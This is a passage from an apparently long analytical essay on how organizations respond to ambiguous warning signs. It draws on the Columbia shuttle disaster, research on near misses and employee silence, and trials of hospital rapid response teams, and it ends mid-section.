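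The theory is harder to apply to this case for two reasons. The recovery window did not close at a single moment, since every month of sales exposed more patients and those not yet harmed could still stop taking the drug. And a trial large enough to measure heart attacks takes years, so the advice to experiment quickly is harder to follow than it would have been at NASA. Merck could still have restricted sales or warned doctors more strongly while it ran a trial. But Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in the year before its withdrawal, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, so even a temporary restriction would have been expensive.

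### Weick and the wrong label

Weick places the failure before the decision about what to do, in *sensemaking*, the process by which people work out what kind of situation they are in. His best-known case is a 1949 wildfire at Mann Gulch in Montana that killed thirteen firefighters. In Roberto's summary, the crew first took the blaze for a "ten o'clock fire," one they would have under control by ten the next morning. Their leader then told them to eat, and later left them for a while to have his own supper. Another prominent member stopped to take photographs. The others concluded that the fire must be ordinary, because nobody would behave like this near a dangerous one.

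Weick thinks that people often act first and then infer from their behavior what must be going on, although they usually imagine that decisions come before actions. Once the firefighters could no longer believe that the blaze was ordinary, they had no other explanation of it to guide them.

Something similar happened during Columbia's flight. On 17 January, contractors heard that they did not need to work on the strike over the weekend. The Mission Management Team skipped most of its daily meetings. Mission Control assured the crew that there was no concern. At the 24 January meeting, a manager reported this assurance before anyone presented the engineers' results. Each of these actions made it seem more certain that the wing was fine, though none provided any information about the wing. The comparison is limited because the fire grew until nobody could call it ordinary, whereas Mission Control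 saw no further sign of trouble from Columbia until the last minutes.

Weick's remedy is to avoid settling a question too soon with a familiar label, such as NASA's "in-family." In 2001 Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described five habits of organizations that do hazardous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. These organizations pay close attention to small failures, resist simple interpretations, watch front-line work closely, prepare to recover from errors, and let the people with the most relevant knowledge decide, whatever their rank. Weick and Sutcliffe call the combination *mindfulness*.

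Roberto finds this valuable but incomplete. He notes that making sense of an event is often hard to separate from deciding what to do about it. He also repeats a common criticism that the research on such organizations may amount to advice to be more careful, with no explanation of how.

### Dunbar and Garud on two standards

Weick's advice assumes that careful people who share what they know will eventually agree on what they are seeing. Dunbar and Garud (2009), in *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning*, doubt that this was possible at NASA. They argue, as in an earlier version titled "One NASA, two modes," that the agency judged its work by two standards at once, crew safety and the flight schedule, and that the foam strike meant different things under each.

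They trace the two standards through NASA's history. In its early years, engineers tested a part, modified it and tested it again until it worked. This was reliable but slow. In 1963 George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, began having engineers test many new components together to save time. After the Moon landings, money became scarce. NASA won funding from Congress by presenting its next projects as if the difficult research were already done, and a "must do" attitude toward deadlines replaced the old "can do" attitude toward problems. NASA's work still required exploration, however. Ron Dittemore said after the accident that the shuttle program was in "a mixture of R&D and operations."

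Engineers and managers watched the same launch film. Engineers concerned with safety saw an unexplained event that called for improvised investigation. Managers concerned with the schedule saw a familiar event with a standard response, repairing the tiles after landing. Dunbar and Garud compare this with a 1972 study of factories by Reeves and Turner. In a mass-production plant, workers could follow simple rules because everyone agreed on how production worked. In small-batch plants, people had different information, so they improvised and knew they had to. NASA's staff could not agree on which situation they were in.

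This account helps explain why engineers who were worried about the wing produced reassuring evidence. Their Crater model predicted that the foam had gone right through the tile, but they then found reasons to discount the result, and each adjustment made the damage seem less serious. Dunbar and Garud argue that the engineers believed managers would accept only positive proof of danger, so they worked to make sure they weren't raising a false alarm.

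The paper goes too far, though, in treating the meaning of the evidence as indeterminate. Whether panel 8 had a hole in it was a physical fact, even if the strike's classification as "in-family" depended on who was classifying it. Engineers and managers could read a blurred launch film in two ways, but a clear picture of a broken wing would have been much harder to read differently. Much of the uncertainty lasted because managers stopped the effort to get such a picture. Concern for the schedule also doesn't explain everything the managers believed. Ham worried about delays, but her claim that nobody could help the crew would have been just as mistaken in an agency with no deadlines.

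### Where the remedies differ

A supporter of the recovery window theory would train leaders to invite bad news and to investigate briefly when it comes. A follower of Weick would try to keep the organization always attentive and slow to apply labels. Dunbar and Garud think neither is enough while two standards compete, and they would change who has authority before anything goes wrong.

Dunbar and Garud propose a standing team for NASA, modeled on the pilot team at NUMMI, a car factory that General Motors and Toyota ran together. Before the plant switched to a new model, managers appointed people from every department to a team that stayed in place until the switch was complete. Its members expected surprises and settled disagreements as they arose. The NASA team would have authority over the whole mission and would give priority to safety. Anyone who wanted to treat an event as routine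 would have to justify doing so. Dunbar and Garud accept that such a team would sometimes act on false alarms.

This differs from common management advice. Antwerp Management School's *Houston we have a problem* (2020), which lists "The Recovery Window" as further reading, suggests forming a task force of experts with a clear mandate when there is a potential threat. NASA's Tiger Teams were supposed to work this way, but somebody first had to recognize the event as out-of-family and give the team its status, and the managers who could do so already thought the strike was routine. A standing team could start work without their agreement.

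Dunbar and Garud also question the advice to let experts decide, because people must first agree on what kind of expertise the problem requires. An expert on schedules and an expert on safety would each see the event as belonging to their own field. Columbia's managers did defer to an expert, but his field was tiles, not RCC panels.

Two events from the flight help compare these remedies. On 22 January Ham asked Lambert Austin directly whether foam was too light to endanger an orbiter. He candidly gave her bad news, but she did not reopen the request for pictures. Encouraging people to speak up would not have been enough here, which supports changing who must prove what. The next day Barbara Conte offered Rocha another route to the military, and he declined because he lacked definitive data. Giving a team more authority might not have been enough either, if its members still thought they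 needed proof before they could look.

The Board's recommendation that NASA photograph every shuttle in orbit avoids both difficulties, because nobody has to notice a sign, speak up about it, classify it or win an argument. But this works only for dangers that someone has thought of and knows how to check for, so an organization still needs a way to handle the others.

### Does hindsight do the work?

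All these researchers knew how the flight had ended. Dunbar and Garud quote the sociologist Barry Turner's warning, later repeated by Sutcliffe, that inquiries study the well-structured problem a disaster has revealed instead of the problem people faced beforehand. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, notes that warning signals become "painfully clear in hindsight." Teaching the case can strengthen the effect of hindsight. According to Bryant University's *A space shuttle makes its launch*, Roberto worked with Edmondson and Bohmer to develop a multimedia version in which students play the people involved. The students know the outcome from its title, *Columbia's Final Mission*.

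This objection applies less to Columbia than to most disasters. Engineers called the strike out-of-family and asked for pictures while the shuttle was still flying, and dated e-mails and logs record this, so the researchers did not have to pick out a forgotten clue afterward. The theory also requires only that managers should have tried to find out whether the wing was broken, not that they should have known it was.

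But hindsight makes the engineers look more certain than they were. They worried mainly about tiles and landing gear, and most of those responsible for the analysis accepted its reassuring conclusion. Vioxx is a harder case, and one expert told Knowledge at Wharton that people would and should argue for years about how aggressively Merck ought to have looked for the problem.

### Only the disasters

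The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. Suppose organizations respond to 95 percent of unclear signs by looking for reassurance. Then about 95 percent of disasters will follow a confirmatory response even if the response makes no difference. To learn whether it does, researchers need to know how often each kind of response ends well, and they can't learn that from case studies of disasters. Choo also based a theory on case analyses of disasters. Finding the same failings in more disasters does not help if the failings are just as common when no disaster follows.

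NASA managers had accepted foam loss for years, as part of what Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance, and their reassurance was usually followed by a safe landing. On STS-27R, by contrast, the crew investigated by inspecting Atlantis in flight, but engineers still failed to understand how bad the damage was, and the orbiter landed safely anyway.

The best reply is that other researchers have studied successes. Roberto cites work by Karlene Roberts, who found slightly fewer than three deaths per 100,000 flight hours among pilots on naval aircraft carriers, a remarkably good record for such dangerous work. The carriers had backups for equipment and people, and let those with the right expertise make urgent decisions. However, choosing only successes creates the same problem in reverse. Marais, Dulac and Leveson, whose criticism Roberto describes, add that researchers observed the carriers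 in peacetime, when safety was the main goal and little competed with it. NASA's managers had to balance safety against the need to fly missions.

A single case also can't show which explanation is right. *Organization at the limit* contains chapters on Columbia by Weick, by Edmondson and her colleagues, by Dunbar and Garud, and by Scott Snook and Jeffrey Connor, who wrote about inaction caused by an organization's structure. The same flight could support all of their explanations. To test them against each other, researchers would have to give comparable groups the same ambiguous warning and vary one factor at a time, such as who has the burden of proof.

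### The signs that come to nothing

An organization that investigates every odd event may have time for little else. Roberto himself asks whether a company can serve its customers while it is "constantly sounding alarms" about weak signals. Dunbar and Garud report that the shuttle had 5,396 documented hazards, 4,222 of which NASA placed in its most serious categories. Insiders told them that foam was not the hazard that worried the agency most.

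That figure overstates the burden, because a hazard is a known way for things to go wrong, and most hazards gave no sign of trouble on a given flight. Still, the number of anomalies in NASA's records had grown into the thousands. Whether it makes sense to investigate them depends largely on what the first check requires. If one unclear sign in 500 is deadly, and checking a deadly sign leads to a successful rescue half the time, NASA would make 1,000 checks for each crew it saved. If a check takes one engineer a day, that is between four and five years of one person's work, a small effort to save a crew. If each check instead uses up a day of a sixteen-day mission, the total is more than 60 missions.

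This is why Roberto and colleagues insist that experiments be fast and inexpensive. Roberto adds that the effort spent on false alarms isn't all wasted, because experts and newcomers who assess many weak signs together may learn to recognize the serious ones sooner and dismiss the others faster. He has hospitals in mind, where staff see many patients and soon find out who got worse. NASA would have learned much more slowly, because the shuttle flew only a few times a year and its engineers often never learned how close a flight had come to disaster.

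### Recognizing a confirmatory response in time

If Columbia had landed safely, business schools might now praise Ham's phone calls on 22 January as an efficient way to clear up a confused request. The theory is of little use to managers if they can identify a confirmatory response only after a disaster.

There is a test that doesn't depend on the outcome. Before making an inquiry, people can ask what answers are possible and whether any of them would change the plan. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why this matters:

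```
new odds = old odds × (chance of this answer if the wing is broken
                       ÷ chance of this answer if the wing is sound)
```

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the wing is broken, and a manager asks a colleague who already thinks foam is harmless. The colleague would say "no problem" 95 percent of the time if the wing were sound and 80 percent of the time if it were broken. Hearing "no problem" lowers the chance of a broken wing only from 2 percent to 1.7 percent. Five independent assurances would lower it to 0.9 percent, but NASA's managers all relied on the same history of harmless foam strikes, so asking more of them added little.

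Now suppose that pictures would reveal a broken wing half the time and wrongly show damage to an intact wing 1 percent of the time. If they showed no damage, the chance that the wing was broken would fall to 1 percent. If they showed a hole, it would jump to about 50 percent, and nobody could reasonably carry on as before. By contrast, if the colleague had unexpectedly said "problem," the chance would have risen only to about 7.5 percent.

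Managers could have applied the test during the flight. No answer to the question of who had a requirement for pictures would have revealed anything about the wing. Ham's remark that nothing could be done implied that no picture would have changed her plan. The question and the remark were both signs of a confirmatory response on 22 January, ten days before anyone knew the outcome.

By the same test, some of the engineers' work was also confirmatory. They adjusted the alarming results for both the tiles and the RCC panels toward safety, without looking equally hard for reasons the models might understate the damage. They wanted an exploratory response and had asked for the pictures that would have made one possible. Without the pictures, their analysis became confirmatory, and managers took its conclusion as independent support for what they already believed.

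## Experiments and surveys on unclear warnings

Researchers have used experiments and surveys to study how people judge near misses and whether they speak up about possible signs of trouble. NASA had problems with both. These studies test parts of the recovery window theory, mostly at the level of individuals and less at its other two levels, groups and organizations.

### Rating a lucky manager

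Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University's business school study *near misses*, events in which luck helped prevent a failure. The loss of foam on STS-112 in October 2002 was one. The foam gouged a booster, but a piece from the same ramp could have hit the orbiter instead.

In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants rated a project manager in charge of a mission. The manager made the same decisions in every case, but some participants learned that the mission had succeeded, some that it had narrowly escaped failure by luck, and some that it had failed. The participants included students as well as NASA employees and contractors.

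Participants gave the lucky manager about the same rating as the successful one. Both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed. This tendency appeared among NASA staff as well as students.

Rating the lucky and successful managers alike may have been reasonable, since anyone who judged only the decisions would have rated all three managers the same. But the participants held the decisions against the manager whose mission failed, and they could have seen the same weaknesses after the near miss. The experiment does not establish whether they were too harsh on the failed manager or too generous to the lucky one. Either way, an organization that questions decisions only after failures will learn about bad ones late. Dillon and Tinsley call this a lost opportunity to learn, for both the manager and the organization.

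NASA's handling of STS-112 fits this pattern. The shuttle landed safely, and a panel of managers declined to classify the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. If the foam had broken the wing, the managers would have examined every decision about the foam ramp.

### Taking a risk after a near miss

A generous rating does little harm unless it affects what people do next, so Dillon and Tinsley also studied choices. Participants planned a vehicle's daily operations on a computer and could look up further information, including estimates of wheel damage. According to the experimental materials, everyone in one experiment saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. The students' instructions described payoffs, so their choices were not purely hypothetical.

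People who knew about the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt the situation was less dangerous, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish *felt risk*, a person's sense of danger, from *statistical risk*, the calculated probability. They suggest that people work out statistical risk by following rules, while felt risk comes from quick associations, so a memory of getting through safely makes the next attempt feel safer.

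A safe outcome can be real evidence of safety, so someone who took more risk after a near miss might simply have judged failure less likely. The researchers considered this explanation but concluded that it did not account for the results, because people felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely.

This example uses invented numbers to show a sensible way to revise a risk estimate. The chance that foam destroys a shuttle is the chance that a large piece hits the wing, multiplied by the chance that such a hit is fatal. Suppose engineers know of one hit in 100 flights, and what they know about the effects of hits is equivalent to having seen one fatal case and one harmless case. They estimate the risk as 1/100 × 1/2, or 0.5 percent per flight.

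Then a large piece hits the wing and does no serious harm. There have now been two hits in 101 flights, and one fatal case out of three. The new estimate is 2/101 × 1/3, or 0.66 percent. The near miss raises the estimated risk because the engineers learned both that hits are more common than they thought and that this one was harmless, and the first finding outweighs the second.

| What engineers know beforehand | Risk beforehand | After a flight with no hit | After a harmless hit |
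|---|---|---|---|
| One hit in 100 flights | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.66% |
| Ten hits in 100 flights | 5.0% | 4.95% | 3.6% |

In the second row, engineers already know that hits are common, so they learn little about frequency from another one and can take some reassurance if it does no harm. But it should reassure them only about similar hits.

Early near misses in a new or poorly understood system deserve the most concern. Debris from the tank alarmed NASA's engineers at first, but they grew used to it before anyone had worked out what a large piece could do to a wing panel.

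### "Almost happened" and "did not happen"

Some near misses make people more careful, and later research suggests that this depends on how people interpret the event. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied people with varying expertise in three settings: households deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, travelers considering a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and operators of an oil rig in the path of a storm. They defined a near miss narrowly, as a good outcome that depended on chance, which excludes disasters that someone prevented by a heroic last-minute effort.

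In Dillon's *Close encounters*, people who thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risk. The paper calls this a "resilient" near miss because it suggests that the system can cope. When information about the event drew attention to the harm it could have done, people saw it as a disaster that almost happened, which the paper calls a "vulnerable" near miss. People given this information were more likely to protect themselves than people given the resilient kind.

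She thinks the two descriptions change how people imagine the consequences, but not their estimate of the likelihood. A homeowner might accept a 5 percent chance of a tree falling on the house under either description, but picture the damage more vividly after hearing that the last tree to fall missed the bedroom by a yard.

NASA could have accurately described STS-112 in two ways. "Foam gouged the insulation on a booster, and the flight landed safely" suggests resilience. "A third of a pound of foam broke off 33 seconds after launch, and nobody knows what it would have done to a wing panel" suggests vulnerability. Only the second description raises a question that engineers could investigate.

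A vivid description doesn't show that an event was dangerous, though, because a manager who wants money for a project can describe almost any minor event as a near disaster. People who hear this every week may reasonably stop listening. It would be safer to require the writer of every near-miss report to explain what would have happened without the lucky element, and how they know. For STS-112, the writer would have had to admit that nobody knew, which was a good reason to test a panel.

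These experiments also tested individual choices, so they leave out group discussion, which mattered at NASA because the decisions about foam came from meetings. Dillon asks which view would prevail in a group if some members saw a near miss as proof of resilience and others saw it as proof of vulnerability, and says researchers should study this next. At NASA the confident managers outranked the worried engineers, so rank may have determined which view prevailed, but one case can't establish a general rule.

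### After a needless evacuation

The opposite worry is that people who act on a false alarm will ignore the next warning. This would be a serious drawback of the exploratory response, since most investigations of unclear signs probably find nothing wrong.

In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the area later that season. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, whose 1998 study Dillon describes, looked for a "cry wolf" effect and found none. The unnecessary evacuation for Bertha had played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to evacuate for Fran.

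This result does not contradict the near-miss experiments. The evacuees had taken precautions that proved unnecessary, while the people in the experiments learned of a danger that had passed harmlessly. A family that left for Bertha knows that evacuating is expensive and tiring, but has no memory of safely staying through a storm. That may be why one false alarm did not make people much bolder.

The hurricane study also covered only one false alarm. A family that evacuates twice might still refuse the tenth time. An organization that investigates hundreds of signs is more like a family facing its tenth evacuation, so the study gives only limited reassurance that the organization will keep responding after false alarms.

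### Anomalies on uncrewed missions

NASA's records can show whether similar patterns appear in real work. Dillon led a study of anomalies, or unexpected problems, on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. Her coauthors included Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and Edward Rogers, the chief knowledge officer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research on when NASA recognized an anomaly as a near miss and when it treated the event as a success. NASA recognized more near misses when its leaders emphasized safety over other goals, such as efficiency, and stressed the importance of the project. It reported fewer when the safety climate was weak, meaning that staff saw fewer signs that their leaders valued safety. Columbia launched during a period of low reporting.

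This is better evidence about organizations than the experiments are, because the missions were real and the engineers had years of work at stake. It also suggests that the tendency to count near misses as successes can change. Madsen attributes the improvement to leadership and says employees are good at sensing what managers "really value."

But nobody randomly assigned leaders to emphasize safety. NASA's leaders tend to talk about safety after accidents, when engineers are also frightened, reporting rules change and outsiders are watching. Any of these could increase reporting even if what leaders said had no effect. The records also omit problems that nobody wrote down, so if engineers in a weak safety climate stop recording minor anomalies, researchers who start from recorded anomalies will underestimate how much the climate matters.

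Madsen, Dillon and Tsinley studied how airlines move from recognizing near misses to preventing accidents. In a passage that Georgetown University quotes, they write that success "tends to breed complacency" because managers settle into routines and stop looking for improvements. Airlines already collect data on many near misses, but Madsen told Newswise that those considered benign "might be slipping through the cracks." He advised airlines to report a wider range of events and to re-examine deviations that had once seemed unacceptable but had become common. Shuttle managers had come to accept foam loss in the same way.

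The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition is already broad, covering any occurrence short of an accident that affected "or could have affected" the safety of an aircraft's operation. Every loss of foam from the bipod ramp would have qualified. But a broad definition is of little use if staff file reports and managers take no further action once the flight lands safely.

### Silence about ambiguous threats

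An organization usually can't judge a warning until someone mentions it. Park and colleagues used field surveys and *preregistered* experiments to study why people often stay silent. In a preregistered experiment, researchers record their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to search the results afterward for something that looks like a discovery.

Hyunsun Park of Georgia Tech and Subrahmaniam Tangirala of the University of Maryland summarized the research for managers in *Why Employees Stay Silent When They See Warning Signs of a Problem* (2025). They describe ambiguous threats as complex, unpredictable and often unprecedented. Their example is a chemical plant where workers sometimes notice a faint smell. The sensors show nothing abnormal and inspectors find no leak, but over time more workers complain of mild symptoms.

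They first asked 102 employees and managers in various industries how they had reacted to different threats. People who had faced a clear threat recalled discussing it openly and quickly thinking of solutions. At a chemical engineering company, for instance, accidents had risen because workers were not using enough protective equipment, so everyone could see what to change. Ambiguous threats led to disagreement about whether there was a problem. A team at an electronics company dismissed the first failures of a component as isolated, but the failures became a crisis and the company lost a key client.

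These interviews are useful for finding ideas to test, but the people interviewed already knew how their stories had ended. The researchers therefore also surveyed 436 people at an oil and gas consulting company, whose work includes drilling and controlling pressure. Park and Tangirala report that employees were less likely to speak up when the signs of a possible engineering hazard were more ambiguous.

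The survey covered people who deal with real hazards, but only at one company, and it cannot separate the effect of ambiguity from the effects of other differences between ambiguous and clear signs. Ambiguous signs may be harmless more often, take longer to explain, or concern parts of the work that nobody is responsible for, so some of the silence might have been sensible.

The experiments, with 1,193 employees from various industries, deal with this problem by controlling what people see. In one, participants joined a simulated research team developing a cosmetic product. Customers who tried it reported mild symptoms, such as slight skin irritation, that could have been trivial or a sign of a serious health risk. Participants were more likely to leave the problem to their manager than to analyze it or raise a concern themselves.

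(The number of participants depends on who is counting. Georgia Tech's *Hyunsun Park’s Research Discovers That a Preoccupation With Failure Empowers Employee Voice* gives "over 1,400" for the interviews, field studies and experiments together, while the separate figures for the three add up to 1,731.)

Leaving a problem to a manager does no harm when the manager has the same information and time to think about it, but it is dangerous when each side assumes the other is dealing with the problem. During Columbia's flight, NASA's head of safety said he would defer to shuttle managers, who were relying on engineers' analysis and a tile specialist's advice, and none of these people had seen the wing.

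### Not noticing, as opposed to not daring

Most earlier research on silence treats it as a decision. An employee sees a problem, weighs the chance of doing some good against the risk of looking foolish or being punished, and keeps quiet if the risk seems too great. Written as a rule, the employee speaks if:

```
chance of being heard × benefit of being heard > personal cost of speaking
```

Park and colleagues argue that ambiguous threats can also cause silence earlier, before employees weigh whether to speak up. People have limited attention and do not always stay alert to a threat that is hard to make sense of, so they may fail to notice weaknesses in their own work that would make the threat worse.

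Surprisingly, the effect was stronger when employees saw their manager as trustworthy, meaning capable and concerned for the group's well-being. Park and colleagues think people assume a good manager can handle whatever comes up, so they stop looking for problems just when the manager most needs their help. The cost-benefit account instead predicts that people will speak up more to such a manager, because a capable manager can use the information and a caring one will not punish them for it.

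Park and Tangirala suggest in their article for managers that cognitive overload causes this. Employees with many duties turn to tasks they can finish, because an unclear threat takes a lot of thought. Companies also teach people that leaders make decisions and employees carry them out. Park and Tangirala call overload a "likely" explanation, and the experiments did not establish it.

In *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, Morrison and See describe three studies, including a laboratory experiment and a survey of healthcare workers, in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. Pai, part of another group that has studied whether employees feel secure with a boss, told the University of Virginia's Batten School that a boss who makes people feel insecure "limits your ability to speak up." This and the finding on trust can both be true despite their apparent conflict, because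 a secure employee may find it easier to mention a problem and still be less likely to go looking for one.

Some of the people Park interviewed stayed silent for reasons other than inattention. One, who had noticed that some readings looked wrong, told her, "I didn't want to raise a false alarm, so I stayed quiet." Several others had suspected a problem and regretted not pushing their managers to investigate. The electronics team had also seen the early failures but misjudged them. Inattention is therefore one of several causes of silence, and the research does not establish how common each is in ordinary workplaces.

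Columbia's engineers noticed the strike within a day and asked for pictures, so they are a poor example of inattention. Some later said fear of ridicule had kept them from pressing harder. Park's explanation may apply better to people at NASA who heard about the strike and assumed someone else was handling it.

### Why reassurance may not be enough

The usual advice to managers is to make speaking up safe. *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), by the research organization CNA, recommends anonymous reports, freedom from blame, short forms and a culture of trust, which may take years to build. CNA calls these practices "promising" because it collected them from experts and did not test whether they work.

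Anonymity and freedom from blame make speaking up less risky, so they should help people who have noticed a problem but are afraid to mention it. They do much less for people who have not noticed a problem. Suppose employees notice 40 of 100 weaknesses and mention half of those, so managers hear about 20. If these protections persuade employees to mention 90 percent of what they notice, managers hear about 36 and remain unaware of the other 64.

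Trust could even make things worse. If employees who feel well looked after become less watchful and notice only 20 of the weaknesses, managers hear about 18, slightly fewer than at the start. These numbers are invented, and Park and colleagues did not find that trust reduces speaking up overall. Trust also has benefits when a threat is clear. Still, the example shows why a manager cannot take a friendly atmosphere and a quiet meeting as evidence that nothing is wrong.

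Tangirala, Park and Insiya Hussain studied managers who ask for input, using a field study and an experiment with nearly 1,000 working professionals. Some of these managers did not give employees enough credit for answering (Maryland Smith, 2022). Employees who notice this may decide that answering again is not worthwhile.

To address inattention, Park and Tangirala recommend encouraging staff to analyze even small errors and running drills and stress tests to expose weaknesses. They point to Netflix, which deliberately causes failures in its own computer systems to see how well they recover, and to Toyota, where a worker who sees a problem can pull a cord to halt production. They also praise the chipmaker Nvidia for expecting employees to challenge decisions. None of these examples comes from their experiments, which tested why people stay silent but not how to get them to speak up.

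Toyota's cord is the most relevant to Columbia because, besides drawing attention to a possible defect, it lets a worker stop the line to check a car without first proving that it is defective. Rodney Rocha and his colleagues had no equivalent, and had to show a mandatory need before anyone would look.

A manager can also ask questions that take more attention to answer. A busy person can say no to "Does anyone have concerns?" without thinking, so a better question is "What in your part of the analysis are you least sure of, and what would settle it?" An engineer on the foam team could have replied that nobody knew where the foam had hit and that a picture might show it. This advice follows from the attention explanation, but it too needs testing.

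### What people say and what they do

Many of these results depend on people's accounts of their own behavior or on choices in made-up situations where nobody could die, which is a serious limitation in studying whether people speak up. *The cost of not speaking up* (Roberto, 2016) describes a test by VitalSmarts, a company that sells training in difficult conversations. When its researchers asked people how they would deal with a stranger who jumped the line, most predicted that they would send the stranger to the back. The researchers then sent actors to cut in line at a busy mall and filmed the reactions with a hidden camera. People were much more reluctant to speak up than the predictions had suggested.

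VitalSmarts had a commercial interest in finding that people need help with such conversations, and speaking up to a rude shopper differs from speaking up to a senior manager. Roberto says his discussions with managers in many industries support the same conclusion, but this evidence is also informal. If the conclusion is right, surveys and scenarios probably understate how often people stay silent at work, at least when silence comes from fear.

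The bias is harder to predict when people stay silent out of inattention. They cannot report in a survey that they overlooked something, so researchers have to plant a warning sign and see who notices. Participants in a short experiment know they are being studied and may look more carefully than they would on an ordinary day. But they may also look less carefully, because they have less reason to care about an imaginary cosmetic than about a product they have worked on for years.

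Real danger might also change behavior, either by making people more alert or by making the thought of disaster so unpleasant that they seek reassurance sooner. Researchers cannot ethically put lives at risk to settle this, so the NASA records are valuable despite their weaknesses. They come from missions where failure was expensive and public, and the tendency to pass over near misses appeared there too.

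The experiments and surveys also leave the burden of proof largely unexamined. Dillon and Tinsley varied what people knew about earlier luck, while Park and colleagues examined ambiguity and trust. During Columbia's flight, several people noticed the danger and spoke up, but managers wanted proof before they would look. Researchers could give teams the same blurred film and limited time, tell half to show the wing was sound and the other half to show it was broken, and count how many in each group asked for pictures.

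## Hospitals and NASA after early investigation became routine

In 2006, Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson advised companies to amplify weak signals, and one of their models was a practice that many hospitals had adopted. Nurses had a list of early warning signs of cardiac arrest. When they saw one, they called a *rapid response team*, usually critical care nurses and respiratory therapists, to work out quickly whether the patient needed more help. Roberto and colleagues wrote that these teams had "dramatically lowered" the number of cardiac arrests at some hospitals.

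Hospitals with such teams have rules that require them to investigate unclear signs. Similarly, NASA began routinely inspecting shuttles in orbit after the Columbia accident. Both cases involved real work with lives at stake, so the results are a useful check on experiments with imaginary missions and cosmetics.

### How rapid response teams work

Hospitals already had cardiac arrest teams, which are called when a patient's heart has stopped. *A prospective before-and-after trial of a medical emergency team*, by Rinaldo Bellomo and colleagues, describes how this worked at a Melbourne hospital. The switchboard operator announced "Respond Blue" and the name of the ward over the public address system, and three doctors and a coronary care nurse went there. By then there was little time left to save the patient.

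A rapid response team, which Australian researchers call a medical emergency team, is meant to reach a patient before cardiac arrest. The usual criteria for calling one are a breathing rate, pulse or blood pressure outside set limits, a threatened airway, or a sudden drop in alertness. Many hospitals also count serious worry about a patient as a reason to call, so a nurse can call even when every measurement is normal.

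The criteria settle in advance when to investigate, which Columbia's engineers had to argue about during the flight. A nurse who sees a pulse above the limit can call the team without knowing the cause, convincing a senior doctor or showing a mandatory need. But someone still has to choose the limits. If they are strict, hospitals miss patients who are getting worse, and if they are loose, the team is sent to many patients who would have recovered anyway.

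### The MERIT trial

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports the first randomized trial of these teams, in 23 Australian hospitals. The investigators randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. They randomized whole hospitals because a team serves every ward, and nurses who had learned to call it would have found it hard not to do so for half their patients.

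Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*, report that researchers first collected two months of baseline data. Staff at the hospitals with teams then had four months of lectures, videotapes and booklets, and the calling criteria went onto every ID badge and onto posters around the building. The researchers measured outcomes over the next six months. Their main measure combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

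| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without teams | Hospitals with teams | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 | 0.0001 |
| Main combined measure | 5.86 | 5.31 | 0.640 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 | 0.736 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 | 0.599 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.752 |

(The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the teams had no effect.)

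Staff in the hospitals with teams called for emergency help almost three times as often. Every outcome was slightly better for their patients, and the combined measure was 9 percent lower, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

### Why the trial may have missed a benefit

Chrysochoou and Gunn thought the most likely explanation was that the trial was too small. Its designers had calculated that 18 hospitals would give them a 90 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent reduction in the combined measure. But the events were rarer, and the hospitals differed more from one another, than they had expected. Using the actual figures, the investigators estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals. The results are therefore consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

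Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30 percent. If that share held for everyone heading for a bad outcome, the teams would have had to save every patient they reached to reduce bad outcomes by 30 percent. The true share may have been higher, because the figure leaves out patients who stayed on the ward because a team treated them successfully.

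*Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, a commentary in the Canadian Medical Association's journal, suggests that more sensitive criteria, more frequent checks or better monitoring might find more patients at risk. Better monitoring would help if nurses had missed the signs, but not if they had noticed them and hesitated to call. The trial's main results do not distinguish between these two explanations, though they do show that printing a rule on every badge is not enough to make people follow it.

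Preparation may also matter. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports lower long-term mortality at a single hospital after it introduced a team. Staff there prepared for 12 months, compared with four in MERIT, and made 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, 5.6 times MERIT's rate. The paper calls this a larger "dose" of the treatment. But the comparison is uneven, because people recovering from major surgery are sicker than the average hospital patient and would trigger more calls under any rules.

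Another possibility is that the hospitals without teams behaved as if they had them. Chrysochoou and Gunn note that staff there could have read about such teams, and that some cardiac arrest teams may already have come to patients before an arrest. The researchers had tried to prevent this. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, a later analysis of the trial, reports that they did not publicize the study in those hospitals, and that the hospitals' committees agreed to leave their cardiac arrest teams unchanged.

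These explanations are reasonable, but people who already believe in the teams can use them to set aside almost any disappointing result. Chrysochoou and Gunn called it "self-evident" that treating patients early is better than waiting. They also reported that staff at their own hospital widely agreed that the teams save lives, just as NASA's managers had widely agreed that foam was harmless.

### What other hospitals found

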